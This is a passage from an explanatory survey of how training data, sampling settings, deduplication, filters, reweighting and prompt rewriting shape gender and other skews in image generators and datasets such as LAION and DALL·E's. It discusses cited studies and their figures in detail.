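| Training captions as prompts, all | 0.68 |

Similar wording helps because a word can have different meanings. Some training captions used "president" for the heads of local business associations and basketball teams, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced images of national leaders. Together, the two restrictions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

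The last result in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. When a caption states a gender, the model follows it 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for amplification. Even captions that state no gender often suggest one through names, clothes or activities. Guidance can only exaggerate what the caption leaves open, and a short prompt leaves much more open than a detailed caption. The figure of 4.35 points is therefore a better estimate for ordinary short prompts, although amplification varied widely between them. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

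The team also used a gender classifier with a 90% confidence threshold, a kind of filter that performed poorly in tests by Lyu and colleagues. However, they first checked that each image showed a single face, and they treated training and generated images the same way, so some of the errors may cancel out.

In a later study that covered far more words, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures. Their programs found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify. About 42% were men and 35% were women, the same six-to-five ratio as in the guidance example. The rest were unclear or in mixed groups.

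The team then looked at words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of pictures showing women, counting only pictures that showed just men or just women. They compared this with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word. The correlation between the two shares was 0.80, so a straight line based on the training data accounts for about 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the pictures used to test it.

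Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure describes how the bias varies from word to word, not how large it is. If a model drew women 20 percentage points less often than its data for every word, the data would predict 100% of the variation, even though the model drew far too few women. A high figure is therefore compatible with strong amplification. The remaining 30–40% is not necessarily amplification either, because it includes any effect of the data that a simple count misses. For example, a word can pick up a gender from other words that often occur near it.

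The comparison also used a substitute dataset, since these Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same source. It also counted all captions together, whereas Seshadri and colleagues separated those that state a gender from those that don't. Correcting either difference might raise the 64%.

The annotations also show skews beyond gender. In pictures whose captions contain crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high. The team could not determine how much models learn the racial skews, because too few pictures with the relevant words in their captions showed people who were not white.

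### How the sampling procedure changes the skew

The same trained model can produce different shares of men and women depending on how the images are generated, although both comparisons treat its skew as fixed. Roos and colleagues first tested this on small models with a known bias. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own background colour in 90% of the pictures. The trained model paired digits with their usual colours less often than the data did when guidance was weak and denoising steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong. The team could therefore reduce or amplify the bias without retraining the model.

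They then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 denoising steps. As the number of steps rose, the share of men increased from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Picture quality stopped improving fairly early, while the skew continued to grow. A developer could therefore use fewer steps to limit the skew somewhat with little loss of quality, though even the best setting produced women in only about one picture in twenty.

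Roos and colleagues suggest that with few steps, numerical errors push pictures away from the learned distribution and towards rarer results. With many steps, the sampler follows the learned distribution more closely. The experiments do not confirm a single cause. In the digit tests, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise, but with Stable Diffusion it mattered even without fresh noise.

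The team did not measure the share of men among comparable training pictures, so the lawyer experiment cannot show whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the bias in its data. It does show that studies should report their sampling settings. Some of the 4.35 points that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain may come from guidance, which is a sampling setting, and not only from training.

### Choosing a yardstick

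Whether a generator is biased depends on what one compares it with. In the example of the doctors, the training pictures show 30% women. According to a Bloomberg figure cited by Hammad and Sowah, women make up 39% of real doctors. Equal shares would mean 50%. The same output can pass one test and fail another:

| Women among generated doctors | Compared with the training data (30%) | Compared with the profession (39%) | Compared with equal shares (50%) |
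|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | amplifies the skew | 23.5 points too low | 34.5 points too low |
| 30% | faithful | 9 points too low | 20 points too low |
| 39% | reduces the skew | matches | 11 points too low |
| 50% | removes the skew | 11 points too high | matches |

Comparing generated images with the training data is the right way to find out how much skew the model or sampler adds. It is a poor test of whether the images are acceptable, because a model that matches a badly skewed dataset would pass. Outsiders also cannot make this comparison for models such as DALL·E 3, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

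Labour statistics can show how realistic the gender balance in generated pictures is, but they vary by country and cover only occupations. Girrbach and colleagues compared their generated pictures with US workforce figures for 365 jobs. Depending on the model, the models overrepresented men in 79% to 88% of majority-male jobs and women in 41% to 63% of majority-female jobs. The researchers call this "bias amplification", but they compared the pictures with the workforce and not with the training data, which may have been just as skewed.

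The paper states that, in occupations where most workers are women, the Stable Diffusion models reduced the skew more often than they increased it. Its own figures contradict this for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which increased the skew in 53% of those occupations. "Reduced" can also be misleading, because the study counts a fall in the majority's share as a reduction even if a model draws only 5% women for an occupation that is 60% women.

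Hammad and Sowah used an even split between men and women as their standard, which is simple to test and needs no statistics on the real workforce. More than 110 of their 120 combinations of model and profession differed significantly from it. Women made up 73% of DALL·E 3's pilots, which is closer to an even split than a model that draws only men would be. But women make up 5.8% of real pilots, according to a survey that Hammad and Sowah cite, so the model that draws only men would be much closer to the real profession.

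Measurements cannot determine which of these a company should aim for. An advertiser who wants a varied group of people and a teacher who wants a realistic picture of a 1950s cockpit need different results from the same word.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to train on equal numbers of men and women for each word. A faithful model would then draw equal numbers, and the guidance formula would leave them equal if the overall mix were also even. But this can fail, as the calculation for mechanics shows. If a developer balanced the 50 women and 150 men by adding 100 pictures captioned "female mechanic", the dataset would contain 150 of each, but the pictures whose captions state no gender would still be 13% women. A model that distinguished well between captions that state a gender and captions that don't would hardly change its response to the prompt "mechanic".

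The developer would have to balance the pictures whose captions resemble real prompts, and repeat this for thousands of words. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts. For example, deleting "female" from the captions of female mechanics would raise the share of women among mechanics whose captions don't mention gender, without adding any pictures. It would also leave the model fewer examples for learning to follow requests for a woman.

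Other steps in preparing data can upset the balance again. For example, OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Deduplication can also affect some groups more than others.

### Correcting a trained model

Researchers can also adjust a finished model, but this may work only for the kinds of prompt they tested. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions. They had a language model write prompts one word at a time, without mentioning gender. At each step, the program kept wordings that read naturally and raised the estimated chance that the image would show a man. A simple classifier estimated this chance from the image model's internal signals. They then discarded the 10% to 22% of prompts that gave the gender away.

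| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Men with hand-written prompts | Men with prompts found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned to reduce bias | 49% | 76% |
| Corrected during generation | 31% | 67% |

The fine-tuned version is almost perfectly balanced on hand-written prompts but heavily skewed when certain details are added. Words connected with technology and concentration tended to produce men, and words connected with crafts and emotion tended to produce women. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The search is designed to find the worst cases, so ordinary users of the corrected model should not expect to see 76%. But its prompts read like ordinary requests, and a test based only on short occupation prompts would miss the problem. The version corrected during generation overcorrects, producing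 69% women on ordinary prompts.

This study dates from 2026 but tested older models, including Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux in additional experiments. The other counts cover models released by 2025. We therefore cannot use these percentages to judge how skewed the image generators of late 2026 are, especially since companies can change a product's behaviour without retraining the model.

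### Rewriting the prompt

Companies can change the gender balance of the output without retraining the model by adding a gender to the prompt before the model receives it. This works because models reliably follow a gender stated in the prompt. If a program adds "woman" to half of all requests for a doctor and "man" to the other half, about half of the pictures will show women, whatever the skew in the training data.

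The result depends on how often the program adds each word. Suppose it adds "woman" to half of the requests and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model draws 30% women when the prompt states no gender, the total is 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% women. A rewriting rule that only adds the under-represented group can therefore reverse a skew, and this may have happened with DALL·E 3. But the rewritten prompts that Hammad and Sowah quote include one man as well as one woman, so OpenAI's rule must have been more complicated.

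OpenAI introduced a correction of this general kind for DALL·E 2 in 2022. It applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter", and its stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. For gender, that aim is close to the equal-shares yardstick and far from the real proportion of women among firefighters. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level" and did not confirm that it rewrote prompts. DALL·E 3 later returned the changed prompts, which is direct evidence of rewriting in that model.

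OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If it compares two proportions, the starting rate cannot have been above 8.3%, because twelve times that is 100%. The improvement could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation was internal, and the published figure measures perceived diversity, so it does not show the shares of men and women or how many images the change made worse.

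Rewriting prompts can make images worse when a prompt implies who should appear without stating it. Hammad and Sowah recount that Google suspended Gemini's generation of people in February 2024, after it drew Black men as Nazis. They blame an excessive attempt at inclusion, but do not establish that Gemini was rewriting prompts. A rule that adds a random gender or ethnicity wherever a prompt leaves them unspecified would produce the same kind of error, because a prompt such as "a German soldier in 1943" states neither.

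Rewriting prompts also takes control away from users, as the failed request to leave "A Doctor" unchanged shows. The added details can introduce new skews. Adding "compassionate eyes" or "intense focus" may change the gender of the person pictured as well as their expression. The underlying model stays the same, so anyone who uses it without the rewriting step will get the original skew.

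## When duplication and gender skew meet in one dataset

While preparing DALL·E 2, an image generator, OpenAI had to deal with both duplication and gender skew in the same hundreds of millions of captioned training images from the internet. According to the company's 2022 account, near-identical pictures made early models reproduce training images, and a safety filter skewed the data by removing more pictures of women than of men.

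### Copied images in DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI tested how often its early models copied training images by generating an image for each of 50,000 prompts from the training data. A program ranked the results by similarity to the training image paired with each prompt, and the team checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true copies, less than 1% of the generated images.

Almost all of the copied images were simple vector graphics, which contain little detail and are probably easy to memorise. The copied images also all had many near-duplicates in the training data. In OpenAI's example, a drawing shows a clock at one o'clock, and the data also contains the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. The watch adverts described earlier instead show different watches at the same time.

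Like Abbas and colleagues, the team searched for duplicates only within clusters of similar images. In a test on part of the data, a search with 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the data moves the cluster boundaries, so the team made five clusterings and searched for each image's duplicates in all five clusters that contained it. This found 97% of the pairs. If each clustering had missed a random 15%, all five together would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000. They missed 3%, which suggests that some pairs are hard for any clustering to keep together, probably because the images are less alike.

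Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, since pictures of the same clock showing different times might help it learn to tell those times apart. The team trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, with identical settings, and human raters slightly preferred the second.

The team then repeated the copying test and found no copies, even when they compared each of the 50,000 new images with the whole training set. Zero copies in 50,000 images puts the true rate for such prompts below about 0.006%, with 95% confidence. However, the test used only one image per prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* searched Stable Diffusion for copies by generating 500 images for each caption, using the captions of the most heavily duplicated training images. A search of that kind might find copies that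 OpenAI's test missed.

### A safety filter that removed more women

The gender problem came from an attempt to make the model safer. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent images, then removed every image they flagged. The team set the classifiers to flag doubtful cases too, because teaching a finished model something new is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images did not break the company's content rules.

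To test the effect, the team trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the filters may remove more images of women because web images may show women in sexual contexts more often, and because the classifiers may be biased.

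Caption counts confirmed the imbalance across the whole dataset. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

These averages are too small to explain the result for "a ceo". Suppose men appeared in 70% of the CEO pictures before filtering. Removing 6% of the men's pictures and 14% of the women's would raise that share only to 71.8%. Guidance can exaggerate a skew during generation, but it would not magnify this change if the same cuts applied to the whole dataset, because the formula compares the odds for a caption with the odds for the dataset. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the women among CEO pictures, or some other part of training may have magnified the difference. OpenAI does not say how many images it compared, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

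OpenAI reweighted the remaining images to correct the imbalance. Its account gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, dogs make up a third of what remains. Doubling the loss on every dog photograph restores the balance, just as including each one twice would.

The real dataset had no such labels for every kind of image the filters might affect. The team therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each image the weight

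w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so each dog image gets a weight of 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered data and two thirds of the filtered data, so each cat image gets a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog image.

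This works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn exactly which images the filter removes. It would give all the remaining images the same weight, because filtering makes each of them more common by the same factor, and dogs would remain at one third. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but could not predict with certainty whether the filter would remove a particular image.

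After further training with these weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had shown bias. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. OpenAI swaps the two words when it restates the earlier figures, giving 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman", so it is unclear which word ended up slightly more common than before. Either way, the gap between the two changes in frequency shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

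This correction aimed to match the unfiltered data, and a model trained on that data already produced more pictures of male than female CEOs. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. A large weight brings back some of the risk of duplication, since a weight of 4 acts like four copies. The average correction here was much smaller, because giving pictures of women about 9% more weight than pictures of men would make up for the larger share of them that the filter removed.

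### How the two problems differ

| | Duplication | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| What the data over-counts | one item | a pattern across different items |
| How it shows in the output | a copy of a training example | a lopsided mix |
| How to test for it | search for the nearest training example | count groups over many outputs |
| What fixes it | removing extra copies | rebalancing or reweighting the groups |

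A single output can prove that a model copies, if someone finds the original, but showing gender skew takes many pictures. Even ten pictures of CEOs are weak evidence, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would still produce at least seven men in ten pictures about 17% of the time. It would produce at least 70 men in 100 pictures only about once in 25,000 tries.

The tests also require different access. Searching for copies requires the training data, or at least a known original, which outsiders often lack. Anyone who can use a generator can count the men and women in its images, but checking whether the model amplified a skew requires the training data too.

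Deduplication does not correct gender skew, because it leaves 700 portraits of different male executives in place. Reweighting men and women to equal totals can leave hundreds of copies of one portrait in the data, and a model may still memorise it.

Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning act more like copies as models become more capable, which makes the line between one item and a pattern less clear. If the same holds for pictures, a thousand similar portraits of executives might act partly like repeats of one portrait, even though a search for copies would find none.

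### How deduplication can change a skew

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures captioned "CEO", of which 700 show men and 300 show women. Now suppose 200 of these pictures are copies, and deduplication keeps one of each. The effect on the gender balance depends on whom the copies show:

| The 200 copies | Men left | Women left | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All show one man | 501 | 300 | 62.5% |
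| All show one woman | 700 | 101 | 87.4% |
| 140 show one man and 60 show one woman | 561 | 241 | 70.0% |

Deduplication lowers the share of men from 70% if the copies show a man, raises it if they show a woman, and leaves it unchanged if both groups lose the same proportion of their pictures. The skew remains in all three cases.

When all the copies show one woman, removing them worsens the gender skew. Before deduplication, she appears in a fifth of all the CEO pictures, so a model that reproduced its data faithfully would draw her in a fifth of its outputs. Deduplication fixes this by keeping only one picture of her, but it also lowers the share of women from 30% to 12.6%. The 101 pictures of women that remain are all different, whereas most of the original 300 were the same.

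A developer who wants equal shares should therefore deduplicate before choosing weights. With 700 men and 101 women left, each picture of a woman needs a weight of about 6.9. If the developer calculates the weight first, from the original 300 pictures of women, it comes to 2.3, and deduplication then leaves women with only 25% of the total weight.

### What happened when researchers removed half of LAION-400M

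*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how deduplication affects CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. The team took the roughly 375 million images still available from LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, and removed half of them with SemDeDup, the embedding-based method of Abbas and colleagues. They then trained models on the full and reduced sets. General performance hardly changed. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the right label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with half of it.

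The differences between groups of people changed more. One test used FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled with 52 categories, mostly occupations. For each category, the team compared how often the model correctly recognised people from different groups. If a model recognises 80% of the men and 70% of the women in an occupation, the gap is 10 percentage points. The table shows the average gap across the 52 categories and the widest gap in any one of them. The last column is for the team's own method, FairDeDup, which also removed half of the data.

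| Groups compared | Gap, in percentage points | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| | widest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | widest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | widest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
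| | widest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

With SemDeDup, both gender gaps grew, both sets of age gaps shrank, and the results for skin tone were mixed. The gaps are absolute differences, so the table does not show which gender the model recognised less often.

A second test used the models to search a set of face photographs with queries such as "A photo of a smart person". In the top 1,000 results, the over-represented gender exceeded its share of the photographs by about 13% with the full data and 17% with SemDeDup. FairDeDup brought this back to 13%. The results for race and age were again mixed.

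These comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing duplicates. Slyman and colleagues trained every model for 16 epochs, so the models with half the data took about half as many training steps, which could have contributed to their wider gender gaps. SemDeDup also removes different photographs with similar content, as well as duplicates, when the threshold is loose enough to discard half of a dataset. The results therefore apply to heavy pruning, and deleting only exact copies might have a smaller effect or none.

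The team also measured the change in the data directly, on a smaller scale. They deduplicated the FACET photographs ten times with different random clusterings and counted the people who remained. The share outside the largest gender group, mostly women, fell from 32.9% to 31.9% on average. The shift was consistent but small, and FACET may differ from LAION-400M. Researchers could now repeat the count on LAION-400M itself, using the gender labels that Girrbach and colleagues have since produced for it.

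### How FairDeDup chooses which picture to keep

SemDeDup keeps the picture in each group of duplicates that is farthest from the centre of its cluster. The choice makes little difference to general performance, so Slyman and colleagues use it to improve the balance between groups of people:

- The developer lists the groups that the data should represent. The team used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.
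- The program computes an average embedding for each combination from three short captions, such as "A photo of a" followed by the description.
- Within each cluster of similar images, it tracks how closely the pictures it has kept so far match each description.
- From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the picture that best matches the least represented description.

Suppose the program has so far kept mostly men from a cluster of pictures of doctors. If the next group of similar pictures includes both a man and a woman, it will tend to keep the woman. The program tracks the balance separately in each cluster, because otherwise it could make up for missing female doctors by keeping extra female nurses.

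FairDeDup reduced both gender gaps compared with SemDeDup, and the widest gap was slightly smaller than with the full data. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 5.9 to 7.5 points. In the FACET count, FairDeDup restored a little over a third of the gender share that SemDeDup had removed.

The method can improve the balance only when a group of duplicates contains different people. In the CEO example, all 200 copies show the same woman, so FairDeDup would keep one of them, as any other method would. The program also cannot choose between male and female dancers if it puts them in separate clusters. The choice also depends on how the embedding model represents words such as "woman", so any bias in that model can affect the selection.

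### Image filters that favour one group

Quality filters can change a dataset's gender balance even when they are unrelated to sexual content. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) examined a filter that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP model scores as the best matches. DataComp, an open project for comparing ways of selecting training data, used this filter, and LAION used a similar one.

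The team applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs, then ran Amazon's face-analysis program on a random sample of 100,000. About 11,000 images contained a single face. The share of these labelled "male" rose from 58.7% before filtering to 62.1% after. Images labelled "male" therefore outnumbered those labelled "female" by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after. With a second way of assigning gender, the male lead was smaller but also grew, from about 26% to 39%.

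The effect depended on age. The filter kept 20% to 24% of the pictures of women between 40 and 69, compared with 28% for men of the same ages. For people under 20, it kept a larger share of the pictures of girls and young women than of boys and young men. In both cases, the group that already had more pictures ended up with an even larger share. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people passed less often than those about most other groups, and English captions passed more often than captions in any other common language.

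Hong and colleagues caution that the gender and age labels are a program's guesses, and that the differences between groups may not come from how CLIP treats the people pictured. For example, pictures of one group might more often come from websites with accurate captions.

Another common filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, favours images whose captions mention women. It rates how attractive a picture is, and Stability AI used a dataset selected with it to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that captions of the highest-rated images mentioned women more often than expected, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions in this group, and "transgender" in nine.

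Having more pictures of women in a dataset does not necessarily lead a model to generate more women in a particular occupation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion still generated mostly men for many jobs. Because guidance pushes the images generated for each word away from the dataset average, adding pictures of women everywhere except under "doctor" can raise the share of men among generated doctors.

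### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, according to the company, reduced the bias against generating women. The card gives no figures for the change, so this approach cannot be compared with the reweighting used for DALL·E 2.

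In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the generated images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then adjusted how ChatGPT rewrites prompts so that they ask for more varied people. Prompt rewriting probably contributed to the many female professionals that Hammad and Sowah counted in DALL·E 3's pictures, but the model already tended to draw women before the adjustment. The looser filters could be one reason, though the trial can't confirm that because the result also depended on what users asked for and how ChatGPT expanded their requests.

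### Text filters and the people they remove

Filters for language-model data can also favour men or women, depending on what they select for. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl. They identified the people named in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table covers four of the filters and combines the figures for Western and post-colonial people. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities.

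| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The word list removes women's mentions at almost twice the rate of men's, but it removes so little text that the overall balance hardly changes. The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, have a larger effect and raise women's share. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters increase the under-representation of women. That is correct for most of the harm filters they tested, but quality filtering could more than offset the effect. The starting share of 21.5% is also uncertain, because the method counts only people with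 an entry in the database, which contains more men than women.

Which women a filter removes may matter more than how many. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations removed most often were similar to the most common ones. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that sexual content accounts for part of the difference between men and women.

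A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger percentages for the same word list. The list flags 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 76.8% of sentences about transgender people compared with 48.5% for people described as cisgender. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they do not mean that the word list would remove most text about women. The higher rate for women could also arise partly because the other three filters flagged more of the sentences about men.

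In the same study, two people judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Many of the sentences were chosen because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so this figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong on ordinary text.

Filters can also disadvantage groups because of how their members write. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often under-represented in open training collections, and cites earlier evidence that the word list used to filter C4 removes a disproportionate amount of it.

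These text studies measured the effects of filtering, not deduplication. How deduplication would change the balance of men and women in text depends on whose pages websites copy most. Stranisci and Hardmeier's method could measure this change by counting the men and women named in a collection before and after removing near-duplicates.
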